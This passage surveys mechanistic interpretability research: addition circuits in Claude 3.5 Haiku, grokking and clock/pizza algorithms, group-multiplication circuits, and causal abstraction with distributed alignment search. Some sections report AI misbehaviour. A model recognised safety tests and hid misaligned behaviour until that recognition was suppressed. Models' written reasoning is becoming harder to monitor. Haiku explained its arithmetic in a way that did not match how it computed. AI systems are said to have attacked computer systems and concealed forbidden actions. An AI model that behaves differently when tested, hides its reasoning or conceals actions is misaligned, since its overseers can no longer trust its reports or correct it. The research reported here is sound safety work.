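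Let m be the estimate of the sum and d the last digit of the sum. The answer is the number ending in d that is closest to m. Here m is 92 and d is 5, so the nearby candidates are 85, 95 and 105, and the closest is 95. This procedure works whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, and it doesn't require carrying a digit.

Ameisen and colleagues call the features for pairs of digits a lookup table, and give a reason why the model needs one. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c. It follows that

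f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

A feature for "the sum is 5" has to fire for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, which makes the left side positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature also fires for a sum of 4 or 6. No feature can compute the sum from the separate numbers in one step, so the model needs intermediate features for particular combinations.

The interventions largely fit the graph:

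| Suppressed features | Result |
|---|---|
| Last digit of either number | The last-digit path weakens, but "sum near 92" mostly survives |
| "Ends in 6" | The model confidently answers 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | The model answers 91 |
| Approximate size of either number | The size path weakens, but the last-digit path survives |
| Lookup feature for 6 and 9 | The answer spreads over a range of 5 |
| "The sum is 95" | The answer spreads over a wider range |

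The answer 98 looks as if the model had added the remaining 9 to itself and kept the tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should make the model add 6 + 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against inferring much from such numbers.

### What the model says it did

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. The graph for the answer 95 in that conversation contained the same features as the graph for the sum alone.

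The answer of 98 does not rule out carrying, since 9 + 9 also carries a 1. The first row of the table is better evidence against carrying. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones, so suppressing the last digits should also disturb the estimate of the sum's size. It mostly did not, though the error terms could still contain a carry.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. A model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to do sums through whatever weight changes reduce its errors, so its explanation need not match the method it uses. Because Haiku's explanation describes a correct way to add 36 and 59, someone who checked only whether the steps lead to the answer would not notice the mismatch.

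### Whether addition has a short description

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They studied two sizes of Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. In the smaller Llama, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic performance. Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern, such as a result between 150 and 180 or an operand with a certain last digit, and raised the logits of the answers that fit. No single neuron determined the answer, but their combined effect gave the correct number the highest logit. On this account, a full description of the model's arithmetic would have to list many separate heuristics. Switching off the neurons whose patterns matched a prompt reduced accuracy much more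 than switching off the same number of other neurons.

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark proposed something much shorter in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They tested GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99, which the models got right about 80%, 77% and 98% of the time. They found that the models represent a number partly as its size and partly as positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, each unit is a turn of 36°. The last digits 6 and 9 are then at 216° and 324°, which add up to 540°, or 180° after a full turn, the position of 5. A network can add angles by multiplying sines and cosines:

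cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

Small networks trained on modular addition use the same identity. To test the idea in language models, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced activations with the nine numbers that describe this representation and recovered much of the effect of patching in the real activations. The fit was weaker for Llama, the most accurate of the three models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark did not establish exactly how the MLPs carry out the trigonometry.

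These accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that applies a threshold to cos(2π(a + b)/10) would fire for sums ending in a few neighbouring digits, and an observer could reasonably call it a heuristic. Conversely, a complete table of last digits produces outputs that repeat every ten numbers, so periodic activations do not show that a model adds angles.

Ameisen and colleagues say that their features broadly agree with the bag of heuristics, but their method may be biased toward that conclusion. Training penalises a transcoder for every active feature, so it might split one smooth trigonometric computation into separate table entries. Damaging the parts that handle 6 and 9 would be a more direct test. If the model uses a table, only sums of numbers ending in those digits should become less accurate, but if it adds angles, many other sums should also become slightly less accurate.

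Other studies support the division between size and last digit but don't settle how the model computes either. Tianyi Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that in GPT-2 XL fine-tuned on addition, the MLPs mainly approximate the size of the answer, while the attention layers mainly compute remainders, such as whether the answer is even. In 2025, Siddarth Mamidanna and colleagues found that several models do mental arithmetic in their late layers and only at the last token, after a few middle layers have moved information about the numbers to that token.

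How compact the computation is may also depend on training, which ordinarily rewards correct answers but not short methods. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained two small transformers on two-digit addition, one with a penalty on connections between tokens. Both could add, but the ordinary model spread information about each digit over all positions, while the penalised model used a few connections that a person could follow.

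The best current description of how Haiku adds therefore has only two variables, an estimate and a last digit, but needs a long account of the parts that compute them. A description using only the variables helps predict which errors a given kind of damage will cause. It would not be enough to predict every mistake on ordinary sums, because those mistakes depend on which table entries or angles are inaccurate.

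### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and they call these cases a biased sample. They also judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, and a graph can be incomplete even when it yields a satisfying explanation.

The error terms contain part of what is missing. They have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one stops there. Building the graph from neurons instead would remove the error terms, because a full set of neurons reproduces an MLP exactly. Goodfire's tests of neurons make this option more attractive, but the graph would still be very large, and dropping any neurons from it would introduce new error.

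Attention is a more serious omission. The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position, which for some prompts is the main question. Haiku completes requests for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese with largely shared features, including a group that represents the idea of an antonym. These features turn "small" into "large" mostly by changing which positions the heads attend to, and the graph cannot show this. Lindsey and colleagues describe the case as a kind of counterexample to their own method.

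Later work has started to fill this gap. A head's attention score is the dot product of a query vector from one position and a key vector from another. If both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, and each pair's contribution is a possible reason the head attends to that position. Harish Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic added these contributions to attribution graphs in July 2025. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, November 2026) describes replacing all of GPT-2, including attention, with transcoders. Separate transcoders reproduce the queries, the keys, the values that heads copy, and the MLPs. The query and key transcoders have about 10 to 20 active features per token. GPT-2 is far smaller than Haiku, and errors from so many replacements can build up.

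Draye and colleagues modify the model itself by giving each attention connection a gate that is either open or closed. They then continue training to close as many gates as possible while keeping the loss near a target. GPT-2 used only 0.22% of its connections after this training, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo 7B used 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits for particular tasks then needed up to a hundred times fewer edges, and the heads that accounted for an edge in an attribution graph were much easier to identify. The resulting explanation applies to the retrained model, and the original may have done the same task differently. The method therefore helps a developer who can choose which model to deploy more than an investigator who has to explain one already in use.

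An attribution graph also describes only one prompt. The weights between transcoder features are the same for every prompt, but they are hard to use as a general account because many connect features that are never active together and so have no effect. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often its two features are active together. The resulting ranking of connections makes much more sense, but some connections with tiny weights rise to the top because their features so often occur together, which is only a correlation.

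Researchers can also test a feature from one graph on other prompts. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is active in some academic citations. Volume 36 of a journal that began around 1960 came out in 1995, and the model apparently gets this year by adding 36 to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6 and 9 feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected from the lookup table, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. They also found that Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before it starts a line of verse. When they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the end of the first line in 25 random poems, the next line ended with that word 70% of the time. These tests are better evidence for a general mechanism than another graph of a similar prompt.

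Outsiders can now run such tests. Anthropic has released a library for tracing circuits in open models and has used it on small versions of Gemma and Llama. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the work. In their introduction to those results, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the study of AI models to biology, because nobody designed the mechanisms inside models or living things.

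### Two laboratories change direction

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced on 1 December 2025 that it had shifted away from ambitious reverse engineering over the past year. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues wrote that near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach, and that the field's useful results had come from very incomplete understanding.

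Their experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. They had spent much of 2024 working on them, judging progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations with few features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a given score meant for understanding a model. They learned more from testing concrete predictions. For example, they expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but mostly they did not.

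The team now chooses proxy tasks, which are measurable problems where success would be real evidence of progress towards making advanced AI safe. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda stresses that researchers can test these tasks on today's models. The team's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become good at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did this without identifying a circuit for recognising tests, let alone explaining the whole model.

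Anthropic described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models' cognition at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was a harmless example of a model's explanation not matching its computation. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked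 real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this behaviour.

Neither announcement shows that full reverse engineering is impossible. The DeepMind team says it cannot rule out success with more time and investment, and does not want everyone to stop. Both decisions depend on expectations about how soon results will be needed. If dangerous systems are a few years away, a partial tool that works now may be more useful than a complete theory that arrives too late.

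Critics of the change think it could make the complete theory less likely ever to be found. One critic, replying to the DeepMind post, argued that major scientific discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have said beforehand how their work would be useful. Another pointed out that if a team measures itself by proxy tasks, its methods have to compete with simpler ones that never look inside the model. So the team will tend to keep whatever performs best on the task, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better.

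Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious aim more directly in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Gao argued that circuits had been getting simpler and more faithful, especially in models trained to have few nonzero weights, and that knowing the mechanism behind a failure makes it easier to predict where else it will occur. The addition case gives the second claim some support, because someone who knew about the lookup feature would know to check for trouble with a journal's publication date, which someone who had only seen Haiku get 36 + 59 right would have no reason to expect.

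## Small networks explained down to a formula

Researchers have come closest to complete reverse engineering in small networks trained on a single mathematical task. The best-known task is addition on a clock face, where 4 hours after 10 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a clock with 113 hours, so the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by 113. Their transformer has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It reads a, b and an equals sign, and outputs a logit for each possible answer c from 0 to 112.

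They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network quickly memorised these and failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it became almost perfect on pairs it had never seen. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

### Adding angles

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network then takes three steps:

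1. The embedding converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights give each candidate c the score cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at a whole number of turns, so the right remainder gets the highest score.

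With a modulus of 5 and k = 1, we can do this by hand for 3 + 4. Each unit is a turn of 72°, so 3 is at 216°, with cosine −0.81 and sine −0.59, and 4 is at 288°, with cosine 0.31 and sine −0.95. Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81 and a sine of 0.59. That is the point at 144°, where 2 sits. Step 3 gives these scores:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
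| cos(72° × (7 − c)) | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The answer is 2, the remainder of 7 divided by 5.

With 113 numbers on the circle, one frequency would hardly be enough, because the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer would score 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer one too high would score about −2.

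### Evidence for the formula

The first evidence came from the weights. A Fourier transform measures how much of each frequency a pattern contains. When applied to the embedding, it found a significant amount of only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of those six. The matrix from the neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The rest was less than 0.55% of the matrix's size.

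Nanda and colleagues then compared the formula with the values the network computes. Along the ten directions, cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the MLP's activations. A weighted sum of the five cosines, with only five adjustable numbers, explained 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million logits.

Ablations tested whether the network depends on these frequencies. Removing any one of the five from the logits raised the loss considerably, and removing any other frequency did no harm. Larger changes gave the same picture:

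| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the logits with the fitted formula | 0.47 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.72 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than chance. The formula does the task better than the network, which suggests the unexplained 5% is mostly noise. It also means the formula is an idealised version of the network, not an exact copy.

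By tracking the five frequencies during training, Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit formed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while performance on unseen pairs stayed flat. Performance then improved suddenly as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed what the network had memorised.

One step was still unclear. The formulas in step 2 multiply sines and cosines, but a ReLU neuron does not multiply its inputs together. Nanda and colleagues showed that 433 of the 512 neurons closely fit a formula containing such products, but not how the neurons produce them. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues proposed an answer in 2024, which Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, summarise. Suppose a neuron with phase φ receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) and affects the logit of c with weight cos(wc + 2φ). If the phases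 of many such neurons are spread around the circle, their total effect approximates an integral, which is proportional to

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)).

The second factor is the score from step 3, obtained without any neuron multiplying. But the first factor depends on how far apart a and b are, which is irrelevant to the answer.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, had already found this extra factor in some networks trained on addition modulo 59. They called the angle-adding procedure the "clock" and called a second one the "pizza" because it works inside the circle.

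A pizza network averages the two points. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the midpoint is (−0.25, −0.77), at an angle of 252°. Doubling the angle gives 504°, or 144° after a full turn, which is again the position of 2. For 1 + 1, the midpoint is at 72°, directly opposite the first midpoint, and doubling that angle also gives 144°. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the pizza. Finding the right pair requires absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

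The midpoint is closer to the centre when the two numbers are further apart on the circle. Its distance from the centre is the extra factor, so the logit of the right answer varies between pairs with the same sum:

| Pair (modulus 5, k = 1) | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 4 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.31 |

If the two numbers are opposite each other, as 1 and 7 are on a 12-hour clock, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which isn't in any one slice, so the network can't use it to find the answer. Pizza networks avoid this problem by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. One network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

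To tell the procedures apart, Zhong and colleagues used a measure called distance irrelevance. They took the logit of the right answer for every pair and calculated

average spread among pairs with the same a − b ÷ spread among all pairs.

In a pizza network, most of the variation comes from a − b, so the ratio is low, typically 0 to 0.4. In a clock network, it is typically 0.4 to 1. The main pizza example scored 0.17 and the main clock example scored 0.85. A second measure compares the gradients of a logit with respect to the embeddings of a and b. These gradients are nearly identical in a pizza network, which uses only the sum of the embeddings, and generally differ in a clock network, which multiplies the embeddings. The average similarity was 99% in the pizza example and 33% in the clock example.

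Although both measures are related to saliency, they can distinguish the two networks because the networks give the highest score to the same answer but differ in the scores themselves.

### Which procedure arises when

Zhong and colleagues varied how much a transformer could use attention, from fixed, equal weights on all positions to ordinary learned attention. Networks with little learned attention mostly used the pizza algorithm, and those with more used the clock algorithm. Wider networks needed more learned attention before they used the clock algorithm. They suggest that attention makes multiplication easier, while ordinary layers are better suited to computing absolute values.

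These results cover only networks whose embeddings form circles. Among transformers that solved the task, about 34% of those with one layer had circular embeddings, compared with between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The other networks' embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left how those networks solve the task for later study.

Two papers from 2025 dispute that clocks and pizzas are separate algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) compares both to the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of likely candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the sets share. McCracken and colleagues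 predicted that the number of frequencies would grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and found this pattern in clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs. Networks can succeed with a single frequency, but rarely do, because the right answer then scores only slightly higher than the others.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, arguing that the clock does not arise naturally. They grouped neurons by frequency and examined the inputs to each group's ReLUs. The points for all pairs (a, b) should lie on a circle if the network is a clock and fill a disc if it is a pizza. They filled a disc in both kinds of transformer, including a supposed clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The exception was an MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. It keeps both angles, so its points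 form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

They also proved that a clock cannot appear at this stage if each neuron receives one wave in a plus one wave in b. This assumption already excludes products of a and b, so the argument depends on whether real neurons fit it. McCracken and colleagues measured neurons across many architectures and found that they fit it to a good approximation.

It is harder to say what this means for Nanda and colleagues' original network. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a pizza network, the clock formula explained only about 75% of the variance in the logits, compared with 95% in the original network. Either the original network didn't begin with a pure disc, or a later step removed most of the extra factor. The five-frequency formula still describes its logits well, but the explanation of how the network computes them is less certain.

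### Two explanations of group multiplication

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements with a way of combining them that can be undone. Another is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and unlike in modular addition, the order matters.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained MLPs with one hidden layer to combine rearrangements. They proposed that the networks turn each element g into a matrix ρ(g), chosen so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. The network multiplies ρ(a) by ρ(b) and gives each candidate c the score

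tr ρ(abc⁻¹),

where tr is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal and c⁻¹ undoes c. The score is highest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the earlier formula is a special case. In a network trained on S₅, scores from two kinds of matrix explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and using them in place of the logits cut the loss by 70%. Ablations also supported the account.

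Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same task and architecture in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except in a trivial one-number case. Instead, they found neurons that make simple comparisons. Suppose b acts first and moves object 1 to position m, and a moves whatever is in position n to position 5. Together, b and a move object 1 to position 5 exactly when m = n. A neuron can test this by adding the number assigned to n, which is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, to the negative of the number assigned to m. The sum is zero only when m = n. If the neuron fires, the answer does not move object 1 to position 5, and enough neurons of this kind rule out every wrong answer. The rearrangements that move object 1 to position 5 form a coset, so on this account the networks work by ruling out cosets.

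Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅. In 126 of these networks, removing the neurons that did not fit the pattern left accuracy unchanged. Reversing the sign of the numbers from a alone reduced accuracy to 0%, but reversing those from both a and b had no effect, as expected if the neurons rely on cancellation. They also showed that a network ruling out cosets would produce logits correlated with Chughtai and colleagues' scores.

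### How Wu and colleagues reconciled them

Wu and colleagues found that both accounts described individual neurons correctly but left out how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained what the ReLUs do, and Stander and colleagues had not determined which numbers the neurons must assign to the positions or exactly how each neuron should affect the logits.

The missing structure is a small set of vectors that the matrices only shuffle among themselves. For one kind of matrix in S₅, the set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each rearrangement of five objects shuffles them in the same way. If v and v′ each range over this set and u is a fixed vector, the score for c is

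−Σ (v · ρ(c)v′) ReLU[v · ρ(a)u − u · ρ(b)v′].

One neuron, or a few that act as one, computes each term in the sum. Since ρ(a) and ρ(b) only rearrange the members of the set, the bracket compares two of those members and is 0 when they match. Stander and colleagues saw this cancellation, and Chughtai and colleagues saw these matrices. For the right answer, the pairs that would lower the score most are the matching ones, which contribute nothing.

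The formula also solved the older puzzle of why networks learn one kind of matrix for S₅ much more often than another kind of the same size. The smallest set of vectors for the kind they learn more often has five members, so the circuit needs 25 neurons, while the other kind needs at least ten vectors and therefore 100 neurons.

To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ and used each account to prove a minimum accuracy. A program builds an ideal network that follows the account exactly, then calculates a limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones. If the right answer has the highest logit in the ideal network by more than that limit, the real network must also get it right.

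The coset account guaranteed 0% for every network. The new account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. For roughly half the networks it guaranteed nothing, and many of these broke the pattern, for instance because u differed between neurons. Yet all the networks had the properties that the two earlier papers reported, so those properties alone could not show that an explanation was complete.

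A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset account, since the calculation may have set the guarantee too low. But Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using the coset procedure as described, and the results still seemed to support the account. The original results are therefore only weak support for it, though different results could have counted strongly against it.

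### Why these tasks are favourable

Researchers knew the mathematics of these tasks long before they analysed the networks. This let Nanda and colleagues recognise a trigonometric identity in the weights, and let Stander and colleagues check every neuron against all 156 subgroups of S₅. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that, even in modular arithmetic, some other operations have no known formula to look for, which makes their circuits harder to analyse exactly.

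The inputs are also few enough to try them all, which is impossible with the sentences a language model might receive. S₅ has 14,400 pairs, and *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes a standard split that uses 40% for training and leaves 8,640 for testing. The test pairs combine familiar rearrangements in new ways, so a network can get them right only by learning the rule.

Each of these networks also performs only one task, so its parts have no other purpose, unlike the lookup feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the model uses for both addition and academic citations.

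## Testing whether a network implements a symbolic program

Tests of the coset account of group multiplication mostly checked whether accuracy fell, and the account seemed to pass them even on a network that could not have been using cosets. A more demanding test is to write the explanation as a program, change one of its variables, and compare the program's new output with what the network does after the corresponding change to its activations. Under causal abstraction, the theory behind this test, a program is true of a network, relative to an alignment map, if matching changes have matching effects. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory and shows that many other methods, including mediation analysis and ablation, are special cases of it.

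### Swapping one variable

A program might compute s = x + y and then return s + z. For the input (1, 2, 3), s is 3 and the program returns 6. For (4, 5, 6), s is 9. An interchange intervention runs the program on the first input, called the base, but gives s the value it has on the second, called the source. The program then returns 9 + 3 = 12.

To test a network, a researcher first proposes an alignment map, for instance that a certain hidden neuron holds s. The researcher then runs the network on the base, but replaces that neuron's activation with its value from the run on the source. This is ordinary activation patching, except that the program gives an expected result. The network passes on this pair if its output changes from 6 to 12. An output of 6 would suggest that the neuron has no effect, and an output of 15, the source's answer, would suggest that it also carries z.

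Now suppose the network really computes t = y + z first and then x + t, and the researcher wrongly aligns s with the neuron that holds t. On the source, t is 11, so after the swap the network returns 1 + 11 = 12. It passes, although it never computes x + y. This happens because x and z are both 3 higher in the source than in the base. Other sources expose the mistake:

| Source (base is always 1, 2, 3) | Program's prediction | Network that adds x and y first | Network that adds y and z first |
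|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (4, 5, 7) | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| (9, 0, 1) | 12 | 12 | 2 |

Over all pairs of inputs made from the whole numbers 0 to 9, the network that adds y and z first would pass only 6.7% of the time. Choosing different activations from the same layer wouldn't help, because the layer carries only x and y + z, which don't determine x + y.

In general, let A be the program, N the network, b the base and b′ the source. Let Π(V) be the activations that the alignment map assigns to a variable V, and let τ translate the network's output into the program's terms, for example by taking the answer with the highest logit. The program is true of the network under this map if

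τ(N[Π(V) ← its value on b′](b)) = A[V ← its value on b′](b)

for every variable V and every pair of inputs. The full definition also covers swaps of several variables at once, and requires the other aligned activations to match the program as well as the output. Trained networks seldom satisfy it exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the proportion of swaps after which the two outputs agree:

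IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[τ(N[Π(V) ← its value on b′](b)) = A[V ← its value on b′](b)].

The sum runs over a set D of test pairs (b, b′), and 1[…] is 1 if the equation holds and 0 otherwise. If b and b′ are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA measures only whether the network and the program give the same answers.

### Variables spread over several neurons

Trained networks rarely devote one neuron to one variable. Suppose two hidden neurons each mix s with z:

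h₁ = 0.8s + 0.6z, h₂ = −0.6s + 0.8z, output = 1.4h₁ + 0.2h₂.

The output is still s + z. The neurons have the values 4.2 and 0.6 on the base input (1, 2, 3), and 10.8 and −0.6 on the source input (4, 5, 6). Swapping h₁ alone gives 15.24, swapping h₂ alone gives 5.76, and swapping both gives 15. Yet the layer encodes s, because 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂ = s. If the researcher swaps only the part of the activation along the direction (0.8, −0.6) and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged, the neurons become 9 and −3, and the output is 12.

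Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds such directions by training. For a single direction a of length 1, it replaces the base activation h with

h + (a·h′ − a·h)a,

where h′ is the activation on the source. For larger variables, it learns a rotation of the whole activation vector, swaps some coordinates of the rotated vector, and rotates back. Training repeats four steps:

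1. Pick a base and a source.
2. Calculate what the program returns after the swap.
3. Make the corresponding swap in the network, using the current rotation.
4. Adjust the rotation so that the network's answer moves closer to the program's. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs. A later version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many coordinates to swap. Researchers previously had to find this number by trying different values.

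In an early success, a network received two pairs of shapes and had to output true if the shapes matched in both pairs or in neither, and false otherwise. The obvious program for this task has one true-or-false variable for each pair, recording whether its shapes match. Geiger and colleagues report that this program was not apparent from a trained network's weights, but that DAS found a rotation under which the program fitted the network.

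DAS learns from the program's own predictions, so, like a powerful probe, it may itself supply the structure it appears to find.

### Price comparisons in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. They gave the model a price and asked it to say yes only if the price was between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

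They proposed four programs. All four solve the task perfectly, so Alpaca's answers alone could not show which one it used. The table gives each program's best IIA over all the layers and token positions tested, and the approximate score with a random rotation in place of the learned one.

| Program | Variable tested | Random rotation | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Whether the price is above the lower bound | 50% | 90% |
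| Both bounds | Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 50% | 86% |
| Midpoint | The midpoint of the range | 60% | 70% |
| Range | Both bounds together, as one interval | 60% | 72% |

Wu and colleagues accepted the first two programs and rejected the others. The two accepted programs are compatible, since the lower-bound program doesn't specify how Alpaca checks the upper bound. Their scores can exceed 85% because a swap sometimes makes Alpaca answer correctly on a prompt it would otherwise get wrong. The rejected programs still beat a random rotation, covering about 40% and 50% of the distance from that baseline to Alpaca's own accuracy, so even a score of 70% can be weak evidence that Alpaca implements a program.

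The alignment also transferred to new prompts. After learning a rotation on prompts with the range 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, Wu and colleagues applied it unchanged to the range 2.51 to 5.51 and got an IIA of 95%, slightly above the 94% for the original range. In separate tests of the two-bound program, IIA was 83% both when they put irrelevant text before the question and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of yes or no. In the true-or-false test, the alignment weakened mainly in the last layers at the final token, where Alpaca presumably computes its output word.

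Transfer tests matter because DAS can find apparent structure in a network that has none. In a LLaMA model with random weights, which could not do the task, it found alignments with an IIA of up to 69%, compared with 66% for always giving the most common answer. These alignments scored 0% on every transfer test.

Wu and colleagues also tested 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong. The two-bound program still had an IIA of 71%, which suggests that Alpaca often made its usual comparisons on these prompts and went wrong somewhere else.

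### Applications since 2025

Researchers have since used DAS and related swaps to test more complex programs. In 2025, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues studied how Llama 3 70B tracks what characters in a story believe. In their stories, two characters each do something to an object, such as filling a cup with a drink, and may not see what the other does. The proposed program numbers the characters, objects and drinks in order of appearance and uses the numbers to look up the answer. Suppose the correct answer is the first drink in the base story and the second drink in the source story. Swapping in the source story's number should make the model name the base story's second drink, which is neither story's original answer. A direction that only pushed the model towards the source story's answer would fail this test. Llama's answers largely matched the program's.

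A model asked which month comes six months after August could move around a circle of twelve months, much as small networks do for clock arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used causal abstraction to test how Llama handles such cyclic concepts, and found that it relies on ordinary base-10 addition. In this example, Llama would add 8 and 6 to get 14, then convert 14 to February.

Linguists mostly use the method to locate a single variable. In "Who did the teacher praise?", the word "who" stands for the person praised, so nothing follows the verb. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) tests for a variable that records whether a sentence contains such a word. Copying the variable's value from a sentence with such a word into a sentence without one should make the model predict a question mark where it had predicted an object such as "him". *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized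 Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) makes similar interventions in several languages, including German and Dutch, and reports that the mechanisms follow the languages' grammatical types. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses DAS to study whether a model keeps using the pronoun that a text has given for a person. Finding one yes-or-no variable supports a smaller claim than the Llama stories do, because it doesn't test how the model combines that variable with others.

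### Causal scrubbing

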